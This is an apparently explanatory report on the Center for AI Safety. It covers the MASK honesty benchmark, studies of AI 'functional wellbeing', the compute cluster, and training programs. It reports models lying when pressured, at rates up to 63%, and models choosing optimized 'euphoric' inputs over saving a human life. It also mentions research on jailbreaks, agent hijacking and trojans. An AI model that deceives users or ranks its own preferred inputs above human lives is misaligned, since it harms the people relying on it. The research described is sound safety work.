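| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% |
| o3-mini | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are a baseline and don't describe current systems. xAI's Grok 2 exceeded the 50% limit that the company adopted a few months later.

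A model can have a low lying rate without usually telling the truth. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have dodged the question or had no clear belief in at least 27%. Dodging a question may sometimes be appropriate, but these cases make the headline score look better than the share of honest answers.

The labels seem fairly reliable. The researchers checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterward, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement was true, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. The model evidently still had the correct information when it wrote something else.

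Calling every case a lie is more debatable. A user who orders a piece of disinformation knows that it is false, so the model is helping the user deceive other people rather than deceiving the user. Ren and colleagues include both kinds of deception, and they build the intent to mislead into the prompts without checking for it in each answer. MASK therefore measures a mixture of honesty and willingness to go along with a dishonest request. Both matter for safety, but they may need different remedies.

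Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%). This supports the claim that scale alone doesn't make models honest. It is weaker evidence that scale makes them dishonest, partly because some of the decline may come from the scoring. MASK doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model has no stable belief on the subject, and larger models answer the neutral questions more consistently than small ones.

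Two simple remedies helped a little. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models, by 12.2 points for the smaller and 8.8 for the larger. Low-rank fine-tuning toward an honesty direction in the model's activations, the method from the 2023 work on representation engineering, raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively. Neither remedy came close to stopping the lies, and both tests used models that were already old.

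Ren and colleagues also linked MASK to *Utility Engineering*. They had models rank ten honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and ten dishonest ones, such as forging a signature. Models that valued the honest acts more highly lied less often. This is some of the better evidence that stated preferences are related to conduct, but because it compares different models, it can't show that the preferences caused the honesty.

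### Do models have good and bad experiences?

In April 2026 CAIS applied the same method to AI systems' "functional wellbeing", which means behaving as though some experiences are good for the system and others bad. *AI Wellbeing*, the website for a paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, describes the tests. The paper takes no position on whether models are conscious. According to the Center's *Work overview*, models "behave robustly as though they have wellbeing."

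According to Williams, the researchers put transcripts of two conversations into a model's input, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". A model's own earlier replies also reach it only as text, so this is less artificial than it sounds. Another Thurstonian model turned the choices into scores. The full study covered 56 AI models and included images and sounds. The researchers also used a method for finding a zero point to separate good experiences from bad ones.

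| Type of conversation | Wellbeing score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Providing therapy | +0.75 |
| Coding | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Writing junk pages for search engines | −1.17 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User attempting a jailbreak | −1.63 |

To check the scores against other measures, the researchers asked models to rate their own happiness from 1 to 7. The correlation between these ratings and the scores averaged 0.47 and was higher in larger models. The researchers also gave models a command that would end the conversation, and models tended to use it more in conversations with low scores. Larger models were less happy than smaller ones from the same company.

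Williams accepts that the study found something systematic, but doubts that it is pleasure or pain. A model might have learned which requests are inappropriate, which could lead it both to end such conversations and to call them sad. This would explain the score for jailbreaks, but it fits less well with the score for junk web pages, which companies do not generally forbid. When a user is in crisis, the model's reports may reflect the user's distress rather than its own. Williams notes that researchers at Anthropic found that Claude used the same internal patterns to represent the user's emotions and the assistant's.

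Use of the stop command varied a lot between models. The researchers did not test whether changing the relevant activations would make a model use it, although they knew which direction to try, having trained probes that predicted the models' choices almost as well as the fitted scores did (82.9% against 84.6%). Williams suggests this experiment and also notes that nobody tested whether models act to prolong the experiences they rate highly.

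CAIS then created "euphorics", inputs that a program optimizes until a model prefers them to almost anything else. One was a paragraph about sunlight, fresh bread and good friends, and others were images that look like noise to people. In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. Such a choice may reveal a flaw in how the model compares options rather than an intense pleasure, because programs that search for jailbreaks find odd inputs with extreme effects in much the same way. However, euphorics optimized only for forced choices also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness and made their replies more cheerful.

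The website warns against scaling up research on the opposite, "dysphorics", without wide agreement. That caution makes sense only if these states might matter morally. Two philosophers affiliated with CAIS, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), had already argued in an unrelated paper, also titled *AI Wellbeing*, that on leading theories of belief, desire and welfare, some AI agents may have wellbeing even without being conscious.

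Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that such states affect behavior, so developers should monitor them whatever their moral importance. They propose three tests for a claim about a model's welfare: several measures should agree, the state should predict behavior in new settings, and a model that developers have trained to be happier should still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation. CAIS's results partly meet the first test, and its findings on the stop command begin to address the second.

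### Should an AI care about everyone equally?

Besides measuring how AI systems behave, CAIS has begun to argue about what they should value. *Eigenism* (2026) proposes an ethical theory for minds that people can copy, pause and run in parallel. According to the *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026), the theory gives an AI that shares a unique history with someone, such as private conversations and joint projects, reason to treat that person's wellbeing as part of its own. On this view, control alone can't keep a very capable AI safe, because people may not always have more power than the AI. The roundup therefore calls personalization "a safety property" and says that large generic models serving millions of people are dangerous.

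This is a philosophical argument, and its practical conclusion still needs evidence. A model that shares a long history with a user might protect them, or it might learn to flatter them. The proposal also conflicts with the center's other work. *Utility Engineering* treats unequal valuation of human lives as a defect, and Phan and colleagues count more equal valuations as a success of their training. An AI that cared most about the people it knew would value lives unequally by design. Most people also favor their families, but unlike an AI system, they don't usually advise millions of strangers at once.

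## Who has used its compute cluster?

Researchers need a copy of a model's weights, and hardware that can run them, to erase knowledge from the model or steer its activations. Universities have little of this hardware compared with AI companies. In February 2023 CAIS began offering free access to a compute cluster, a group of linked machines that many people share. It had supported about 350 researchers by the end of 2024. CAIS lists work by professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich, among other experts. The cluster has since shrunk and stopped taking new outside users.

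### Why universities lacked the hardware

Language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of multiplications at once. A GPU card works quickly only on numbers in its own memory, so memory often determines which models a laboratory can study. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, or weights. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take up

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

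NVIDIA's A100, a standard card in 2023, holds at most 80 GB, so it takes two cards just to run the model.

Fine-tuning every weight takes much more. The usual training program stores each weight (2 bytes), the slope of the loss with respect to it (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages that help set the size of the next step (8 bytes). The total is about 16 bytes per parameter:

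70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 GB

This would fill 14 cards and leave no room for activations. A100 servers usually hold eight cards, so in practice the job needs two servers.

The servers also have to exchange results at every training step. If they exchange one 2-byte slope per parameter, they send 140 GB each time. That takes 0.7 seconds at the CAIS cluster's network speed of 1,600 gigabits per second, and almost two minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Over 1,000 steps, the exchanges would add about 12 minutes on the CAIS network and about 31 hours on the slower one.

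Some methods need less memory. Storing each weight in 4 bits shrinks the model to 35 GB, which fits on one card, and low-rank fine-tuning avoids most of the extra memory for training. But these methods alter the model or restrict how training can change it, which is a problem when testing whether a safeguard survives full retraining.

Steven Basart of CAIS called safety research "very cost prohibitive" in *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* (2024), a case study by WEKA, which sold CAIS storage software. He thought researchers should share one cluster instead of each spending millions. Few of them had the space, electrical power or skills to run their own.

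### What CAIS provided and who paid

CAIS rented 256 A100 GPUs in Oracle's cloud and hired staff to help people use them. At 16 GPUs per job, that was enough for 16 simultaneous full fine-tuning runs of a 70-billion-parameter model. Many jobs were much smaller. For example, researchers who train agents by trial and error often need only one GPU per simulation but want to run many simulations at once. Users log in and request GPUs through a scheduling program, which finds free ones. This lets them use 16 GPUs for a weekend without owning them.

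Researchers sharing the cluster kept duplicate copies of training data, and one unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of synthetic data. File lookups were also slow, and about 70% of the storage built into the cluster's machines was unused. CAIS switched to WEKA's software, which pools that built-in storage, and set limits for each user. WEKA reports that storage costs fell by 90% and that the number of researchers using the cluster at once grew from about 30 to more than 200. The second claim is doubtful, because CAIS had given access to roughly 200 people in total by November 2023.

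Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of the charity's 2023 tax filing, lists $2.8 million for the cluster, presumably what CAIS spent on it that year. Spread over 256 cards from February to December, that is about $1.36 per card per hour. At that rate, a month on 16 cards would have cost nearly $16,000, which a well-funded laboratory could pay but most doctoral students couldn't.

It isn't clear which donors paid for the cluster. The most likely source of at least part of the money is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely fund. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022, three months before the cluster opened. *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023), from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, records another $4.03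 million in April 2023. Both grants were for general support, so CAIS could spend them on any of its work.

Projects on the cluster had to concern the safety of machine-learning systems. The Center for AI Safety pointed applicants to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", the 2021 problem list, for suitable topics and considered other subjects if the applicant could explain how they affected safety. Anyone could apply at first, but the center warned on its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* form that places were "primarily for professors" because capacity was limited.

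### How much research came out of it

CAIS has published several counts of the cluster's users and output:

| Date | Researchers | Projects | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 200 | 63 | 32 |
| Tax filing for 2023 | Over 200 | 63 | 36, published or under review |
| December 2024 | About 350 | Not given | 109 |

The first and last rows come from the Center for AI Safety's newsletters reviewing 2023 (*AISN #28*) and 2024 (*AISN #45*). The figures are reasonably consistent. CAIS counted 77 new papers in 2024, the difference between 32 and 109, and the filing's 36 may include a few papers that researchers finished in the last weeks of 2023. The 109 papers had over 4,000 citations by the end of 2024.

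If the cluster cost as much in 2024 as in 2023, CAIS spent about $51,000 per paper. The total cost of the research was higher, because universities and other employers paid most of the researchers.

The count also includes CAIS's own work. Its cluster page lists 53 papers, and Hendrycks is an author of eight, including HarmBench and the paper on representation engineering. Andy Zou of CAIS led a ninth, the 2023 paper on automated jailbreaks. So about one in six of the papers comes at least partly from CAIS, and these are among the best known on the list. CAIS doesn't say how many of the 4,000 citations went to them.

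### Four projects by outside researchers

Some papers, such as *DecodingTrust*, are hard to classify as either outside work or CAIS's own. Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and her colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT models for toxic language, stereotypes, privacy leaks, unfairness and other problems. They found that GPT-4 was more vulnerable than other models to misleading system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The paper won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of its authors worked outside CAIS, but Mazeika and Hendrycks were co-authors, and CAIS listed the paper as its own research that year.

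Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered that a model that learns "A is B" from text does not automatically learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about tests of hazardous knowledge, since a model that fails a question asked one way might answer it in reverse.

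Evans also worked with Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Jan Brauner and others on a lie detector. After a suspected lie, they asked the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, then used a simple classifier to predict from the answers whether it had lied. The Center for AI Safety describes the detector as highly accurate and "surprisingly general". Unlike the detectors from representation engineering, it doesn't need access to the model's activations, so outsiders can try it on a commercial model they can only question.

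Yizheng Chen, David Wagner and colleagues used the cluster for computer security research. They built a collection of vulnerable source code much larger than earlier ones and studied how well deep learning could find the flaws. In another project, Chen and Wagner worked with Zhoujie Ding on detecting malicious Android apps. By providing computing power, CAIS supported part of the proposal on insecure code in the 2021 problem list.

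### Would the work have happened anyway?

CAIS's main evidence for the cluster's effect is a 2023 survey of its users. Of the laboratories that replied, 70% said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had made their research much faster. CAIS didn't publish the number of replies. The users also had a reason to praise the cluster because they used it for free, and a project that was impossible at its current scope might have been possible with fewer or smaller models. The survey is decent evidence that the cluster expanded projects, but it can't show how many of the 109 papers would not have been written without it.

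Some of the papers evidently needed far fewer than 256 cards. Pranav Gade, Jeffrey Ladish and colleagues showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to train Llama 2 to refuse fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. Their trial runs must have cost more than the final attack, but they could probably have found the money elsewhere. This was still an influential use of the cluster, because the result came up in the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Chuck Schumer organized.

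OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights, so the GPT-4 tests in *DecodingTrust* and the reversal curse paper must have run on computers that OpenAI controlled. The cluster can only have supported other parts of those projects.

The case is stronger for experiments that retrain large open-weight models or compare many of them. HarmBench is the clearest example, but CAIS would have needed hardware for its own benchmark whether or not it lent any to others. Among outside academics, a doctoral student without a grant probably gained much more than a professor who could have rented GPUs for a month.

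The cluster may also have helped CAIS build relationships. Dawn Song, Yarin Gal, Jinwoo Shin, Cihang Xie and Matthias Hein all wrote papers on its list, and all five later coauthored *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks. Free hardware can't fully explain Song's collaboration with him, since they had already worked together on MMLU in 2020.

### How access narrowed

In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, chose 27 projects for a $10 million program on AI safety. It promised them computational support from CAIS in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). One recipient, Daniel Kang at the University of Illinois, planned to test how well AI agents carry out complex cyberattacks, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang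 and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*.

By April 2025, CAIS had closed its general application form. In September its website still advertised 256 cards, but CAIS would consider new outside applications only from researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences. By May 2026, according to a copy of the same page, the cluster was down to 80 cards and CAIS was taking no new outside applications.

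Eighty cards are enough for five full fine-tuning runs of a 70-billion-parameter model at once, down from 16 runs on the original cluster. They aren't enough for even one such run on the largest open-weight models, some of which now have a trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model that size needs 16,000 GB of memory, or 200 cards, which the original cluster could just have supplied.

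The cluster hasn't closed. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *Getting Started* guide still told new users to have the head of their lab contact an administrator, so groups that already have access may be able to add members. CAIS still featured the cluster on its front page in November, but didn't give its size or say who could use it.

CAIS has not publicly explained the cut, but a shortage of money is an obvious possible reason. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) made an "exit grant" of $1.87 million, meant to cover about a year of operations, which was less than the cluster alone had apparently cost that year. But CAIS was still advertising all 256 cards almost two years later, so the loss of that donor can't have forced an immediate reduction. CAIS's own needs may also have changed. Its recent benchmarks mostly test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers,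 so for those projects CAIS pays the developers for access and has less use for its own cards.

### Where else can researchers get free compute?

Schmidt Sciences now offers access to its own GPUs. Applicants to its 2026 call for proposals, which did not mention CAIS, could request that access or money to buy computing time. The grants run for one to three years and provide up to $1 million in the lower tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the upper tier. Applications closed in May.

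The UK AI Security Institute leads another program, the AI Alignment Project, with Amazon Web Services as a partner. Schmidt Sciences, another supporter, reported that the project was looking for donations of cloud computing as well as research grants.

A donor can also pay for one laboratory's hardware. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records $2.59 million over three years for the group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a coauthor of the 2021 problem list. That is about $860,000 a year, or nearly a third of what the CAIS cluster apparently cost in 2023, when it supported 63 projects. Steinhardt's group doesn't have to share its GPUs with 200 other users, which makes long experiments easier to plan. But a researcher has to win a large grant to get this support, whereas in 2023 researchers with no grant could apply to CAIS for the hardware alone.

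## How does the Center bring people into the field, and does it work?

CAIS's free GPUs were useful only to people who already did research. Its courses are for people at an earlier stage, and some take students who have never trained a neural network. Its prizes and conference events are meant for established researchers, most of whom don't work on safety.

### Teaching machine-learning safety

The oldest course, ML Safety, is a free set of recorded lectures by Hendrycks, with assignments. It is meant for students who already understand neural networks, and it broadly follows the headings of the 2021 problem list, from robustness to systemic safety.

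In the summer of 2022, CAIS paid students, mostly undergraduates, to study machine learning safety. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* describes a nine-week program in three parts: basic machine learning, with material from MIT; deep learning (the training of large neural networks), with material from the University of Michigan, New York University and the company Hugging Face; and Hendrycks's lectures on safety. The material for the first two parts was already public, and the lectures soon would be. CAIS added deadlines, teaching assistants, other students to work with and a $4,500 stipend.

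Thomas Woodside, who managed the program, wrote a frank report on it. More than 450 people applied, CAIS admitted just over 100, and 63 graduated. Many of the 41 who left had thought the advertised 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration, but nearly half of the graduates spent more than 30. The deep learning part moved too fast, and catching up on it left about two weeks for safety instead of three. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two of them seemed to have enrolled only for the money. The odds of dropping out were about 5.5 times higher for women than for men, with an 80% confidence interval from 2.6 to 12. Woodside regretted not following up more with students who fell behind, especially women.

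In the exit survey, 44 of the 63 graduates said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. All the graduates answered, because CAIS withheld their final stipend until they did. The survey left out the dropouts, whom Woodside asked separately for feedback. If none of the dropouts had changed their minds, the share would fall from 70% of graduates to 42% of everyone who started. Woodside thought the readings should have included more arguments against the idea that AI is dangerous, which might have changed some of the answers.

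About 90% of the graduates already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Two-thirds had read a book on AI safety. The program mostly taught technical skills to people who were already interested. That is sensible, since laboratories need people who can program neural networks, but it is hard to credit CAIS with recruiting these graduates.

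CAIS replaced the summer program with Intro to ML Safety, which offers discussion groups, mentors and a small stipend to people taking the lecture course. Center for AI Safety (2023) reports that two online cohorts brought in about 100 students, researchers and engineers that year. CAIS has also offered $2,000 scholarships to students who find a mentor for safety research.

### A textbook for people outside machine learning

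Taylor & Francis published Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, in December 2024, most of a year later than CAIS had planned. Center for AI Safety (2024) calls it the first comprehensive textbook on the subject that people outside machine learning can follow.

Much of the textbook is about ideas from older fields. It also covers the problem of a single powerful system with the wrong goals, which is the focus of many introductions to AI safety.

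One of these is safety engineering, the discipline behind aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers often measure reliability in "nines". If a system works correctly a share *p* of the time, then

number of nines = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The difference looks small, but at a million requests a day it is the difference between 10,000 failures and 1,000. Engineers also stack imperfect defenses on top of each other. If three defenses each miss 10% of attacks, and miss them independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If one trick beats all of them, the second and third add nothing.

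The textbook also draws on the study of complex systems, whose parts interact so much that studying each one alone does not explain the whole. Hendrycks used the same idea to argue against mechanistic interpretability. Applied to society, it means a company can carefully test a model in isolation and still be surprised by what happens when millions of people and other programs use it.

In a collective action problem, everyone acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose two companies can each test a new model for six months or release it now. If both test, each gains 3. If both rush, each gains 1. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company does better by rushing whatever the other one does, so both rush and gain 1 instead of 3. Better safety research at either company wouldn't change this, but a fine of 2 for releasing an untested model would, because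 each company would then do better by testing whatever the other one did.

CAIS runs an online course based on the book. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collected under the title *Center for AI Safety*, advertised one round that lasted about eleven weeks and ended with a project. The blogger had seen "a decent number of people" enter the field through courses like this one, mainly because they learned enough to know where to go next. This evidence is anecdotal and not specific to the CAIS course, but it comes from someone outside CAIS.

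The course had 240 participants in 2024. By November 2026 the Center for AI Safety was advertising it on its front page with the words "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders". The number is plausible after two more years, but the Center can only hope that the participants will become leaders.

A newer course, Introduction to AI Safety, is on the commercial platform Coursera. It covers what drives AI development, the main risks (such as malicious use, competitive pressure and loss of control) and how companies and governments could manage them. It is probably the easiest way into the field for someone with no background, but CAIS probably learns the least about who its students are from this course.

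### Paying philosophers to work on AI

In 2023 CAIS hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months. According to its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page, it did so because the field was young and some of its basic concepts were still unclear, and because philosophers are trained to work on vague questions. Guest speakers included well-known moral philosophers, such as Shelly Kagan and Hilary Greaves, and technical researchers from DeepMind.

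By the end of the year the fellows had written 21 papers, and not all of them supported CAIS's views. Elliott Thornley wrote about why it is difficult to design an AI that lets people shut it down, and Simon Goldstein wrote about an AI that would want to be shut down. J. Dmitri Gallow questioned the common claim that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like power and self-preservation. Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that one type of AI agent lowers the risk of catastrophe.

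The fellows also started three workshops at philosophy conferences and wrote for newspapers. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which drew more than 30 submissions. The submissions are better evidence than a satisfaction survey because they show that philosophers outside the fellowship spent their own time on the subject, although some may have been working on it already.

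Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks) and some conference prizes. If the whole grant had gone to the fellowship, each of its 21 papers would have cost about $68,000. The compute cluster cost about $51,000 per paper, but that excludes the researchers' salaries, so the fellowship looks like fairly good value.

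At least two of them, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, also stayed with the subject and were still publishing on the wellbeing of AI systems in 2025. CAIS has not repeated the fellowship. Its current one, the AI and Society Fellowship, lasts three months and covers both the effects of advanced AI on society and the institutions that could deal with those effects.

In 2023 CAIS ran a smaller program of the same kind for law, which brought together 20 legal academics, policy researchers and officials for three days. Some of them later founded a consortium of legal scholars interested in AI safety.

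### Contests and conferences

Machine-learning researchers meet at a few large conferences each year. CAIS has offered prizes and hosted gatherings with free food there, both fairly cheap ways to get researchers' attention.

The Trojan Detection Challenge ran at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. A trojan is a hidden function that an attacker plants in a neural network, like the one in the 2021 problem list that opened a door to anyone wearing the right jewelry. Contestants had to work out which networks in a collection contained trojans, and prizes totaled about $50,000. In 2023 CAIS helped run a second competition, which added a track on getting language models to misbehave. More than 125 teams entered and made over 3,400 submissions.

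At the same conference in 2022, CAIS ran a workshop with about $100,000 in awards, some for papers with an appendix on how the work bore on existential risk. That is an odd but clever use of money, since it pays people to think about a question they would otherwise skip. A December 2024 workshop on AI agents accepted 34 of 51 submitted papers.

CAIS also holds socials, evening gatherings for people curious about AI safety. Roughly 300 researchers came to each of two socials in 2023, and an estimated 200 or more came to two in 2024. An August 2024 workshop on the governance of computing hardware had 20 participants, including 14 professors who specialized in hardware security.

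SafeBench, the largest of the contests, offered $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences for new safety benchmarks, in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. CAIS writes its own benchmarks, and wanted other people to write them too, because researchers tend to work on whatever they can measure. Entries could concern robustness, monitoring, alignment or practical uses of AI for safety. By the end of 2024, 120 researchers had registered.

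The top prizes went in spring 2025 to Cybench, which tests models on hacking exercises; AgentDojo, which tests whether malicious text in an email or web page can hijack an AI agent; and BackdoorLLM, which concerns trojans in language models. The US AI Safety Institute had tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Cybench and used AgentDojo to study hijacking before CAIS announced the winners, so the prizes can't have caused that use. Rewarding work that was already succeeding may encourage other people to write benchmarks, but it is weak evidence that the contest produced these ones.

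### The newsletter and the magazine

CAIS's first newsletter, the ML Safety Newsletter, summarizes technical papers for researchers. In the ninth issue, *Verifying large training runs*, CAIS announced a second newsletter that would appear more often, go beyond technical papers and suit a broader audience. This became the AI Safety Newsletter.

The two newsletters together had over 7,500 subscribers at the end of 2023. A year later the *AI Safety Newsletter* alone had more than 24,000, three times as many as at the start of 2024. It published 17 issues in 2024. The archive of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* shows an issue every two weeks in autumn 2026. Issue 86, Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026), came out on November 24, with an audio version of about 15 minutes.

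The number of newsletter subscribers is a better measure of CAIS's reach than of its recruitment, because people can read a newsletter for years without changing jobs. CAIS doesn't report how many of its readers have moved into the field.

AI Frontiers, an online magazine CAIS launched in April 2025, publishes signed essays on AI and its effects by outside experts and people at CAIS. The newsletter mostly explains the news, while the magazine's writers argue for a position, as Hendrycks and Hiscott did in their essay on interpretability.

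### What is still running

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* page divides the projects into active and past, but it is partly out of date. It still lists SafeBench as active and includes a call for questions for Humanity's Last Exam, which was finished in 2025.

| Program | Audience | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ML Safety lectures | Students who know deep learning | Online |
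| ML Safety Scholars | Undergraduates | Ended after 2022 |
| Intro to ML Safety groups | Students and engineers | Listed, but the last reported cohorts were in 2023 |
| Textbook course | General | Active |
| Coursera course | General | Active |
| Philosophy Fellowship | Academic philosophers | Ended after 2023 |
| AI and Society Fellowship | People studying AI's social effects | Active |
| Trojan competitions | Machine-learning researchers | 2022 and 2023 only |
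| SafeBench | Benchmark designers | Ended in 2025 |
| AI Safety Newsletter | General | Active |

Most of the programs that ended were for specialists, and most of the active ones are for the general public. Someone who wants to become a technical researcher can still watch the lectures, but gets less personal help from CAIS than they would have in 2022.

### How much research does a dollar buy?

In 2023 CAIS commissioned models to compare its field-building programs with each other and with alternatives. Few AI safety organizations had tried this. CAIS published the code along with the results.

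The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work (50 weeks of 40 hours), done now, by a research scientist of average ability and at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Other work is weighted against this baseline, so a professor's year counts as ten QARYs and a PhD student's or an engineer's year as a tenth of one.

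For each participant, the model adds up the value of a career:

QARYs = *s* · *a* · ∫ (hours · relevance · productivity · time discount · chance of staying in AI) d*t*

where *s* is the weight for the type of researcher, *a* is ability, and the integral runs over 60 years. It does this once with the program and once without, takes the difference, and divides by the cost.

The simplest example in the write-up is a $200,000 program for 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, would start in two years and would work for the remaining 58. With the program they would study adversarial robustness, and without it something irrelevant to safety. Leaving out the other adjustments, each student is worth

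0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs

so ten students give 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

The full models also discount future research by 20% a year, because early research can shape a young field more than later work can. At that rate, research eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much as research today. In the simple example, the discount reduces the 58 years to the equivalent of about 2.9, so the result falls by 95%, from 58 QARYs per million dollars to 2.9.

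These are the results with all the adjustments, including two comparison cases in which a donor pays an exceptionally able researcher directly to study trojans:

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
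| *Comparison: one scientist for a year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Comparison: one PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The Atlas Fellowship was another organization's program for high school students. Its organizers were too busy to check the inputs, so its figure is the least reliable.

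Programs for professionals did better than most programs for students, partly because professionals can change what they work on immediately, whereas an undergraduate may be eight years from finishing a doctorate. They are also cheap. The social cost about $15 per person, and many of those attending were professors, each of whom the modelers counted ten times. ML Safety Scholars did badly because it was expensive and because the modelers thought it only slightly changed which topics the students later chose. Its 6.4 QARYs come to about five weeks of research for each of the 63 graduates.

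### What drives the ranking

The social's first-place ranking depends on a guess about how much one evening changes a career. According to a reader who went through the code, the social raises the average relevance of attendees' research in the model by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257, and produces roughly half a QARY per person. The reader found this surprising and added that the code seemed to use two different attendance figures, about 312 and 400. For the social, the modelers counted roughly anyone who stayed longer than five minutes as an attendee.

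The benefit estimate for the Trojan Detection Challenge assumes that contestants' average relevance rose from 5.05 before the contest to 5.15 afterward. That change is too small to detect by asking people. If there was no change, most of the estimated benefit disappears.

Relevance also depends on what CAIS thinks is worth studying. The modelers rated trojans as 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, research on AI systems that avoid seeking power as 100 times as relevant, and some other subjects as having zero relevance. They then modeled a hypothetical prize much like the trojan contest, but about power-seeking and with $15,000 less in awards. It scored 9,900 per million dollars, compared with 390 for the real contest, and almost all of that difference comes from the relevance ratings. The modelers accept that two reasonable people could disagree about relevance enough to change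 a result a thousandfold.

Disagreement about the discount rate is more familiar. Someone who thinks safety research will be more useful once there are stronger models to study might value next year's work 20% more than this year's. For that person, a research year eight years from now is worth more than four today, and training undergraduates looks much better. That view has become harder to hold because AI has progressed rapidly in the four years since the summer program, and some of those undergraduates would still be in graduate school.

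Another reader asked which inputs were based on evidence about participants and which were the opinions of CAIS staff, and whether CAIS had changed its plans because of the results. According to the write-up, most of the inputs were quick second-hand guesses, adjusted afterward to make them consistent. The modelers wanted the figures to start a discussion rather than settle it. They deserve credit for publishing work that outsiders could examine and criticize.

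Even taken at face value, the ranking is a poor guide to what to fund. A second social at the same conference would attract mostly the same people, so spending a million dollars on socials would not produce 29,000 QARYs. The workshop result is more practical. The modelers estimated that cutting the workshop's awards by $75,000 would preserve about 70% of its benefit, which suggests that most people came for reasons other than the prize money. CAIS later ran SafeBench, which offered far larger prizes, but a donor paid for them and they rewarded a finished product.

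The unit also excludes everyone who isn't a researcher, such as a member of Congress who takes the textbook course or a journalist who reads the newsletter. Much of CAIS's current teaching is for such people, so the models can't be used to judge whether it is worth the cost.

### What became of the participants

Woodside called later surveys "the real test" of the summer program and planned one for the spring of 2023. CAIS's reviews of 2023 and 2024 do not report what the graduates were doing by then. They give attendance, subscriber numbers and some immediate feedback. For example, every researcher who answered the survey after the three-day law workshop reported new research ideas, but people nearly always do after events like this.

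Other programs have had outside evaluations. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* examined a program in which newcomers work on safety projects in teams. Arb Research used a grants database to estimate that supporting one person through a year of AI safety training costs about $53,000, and concluded that the camp produced new researchers for a similar amount or less.

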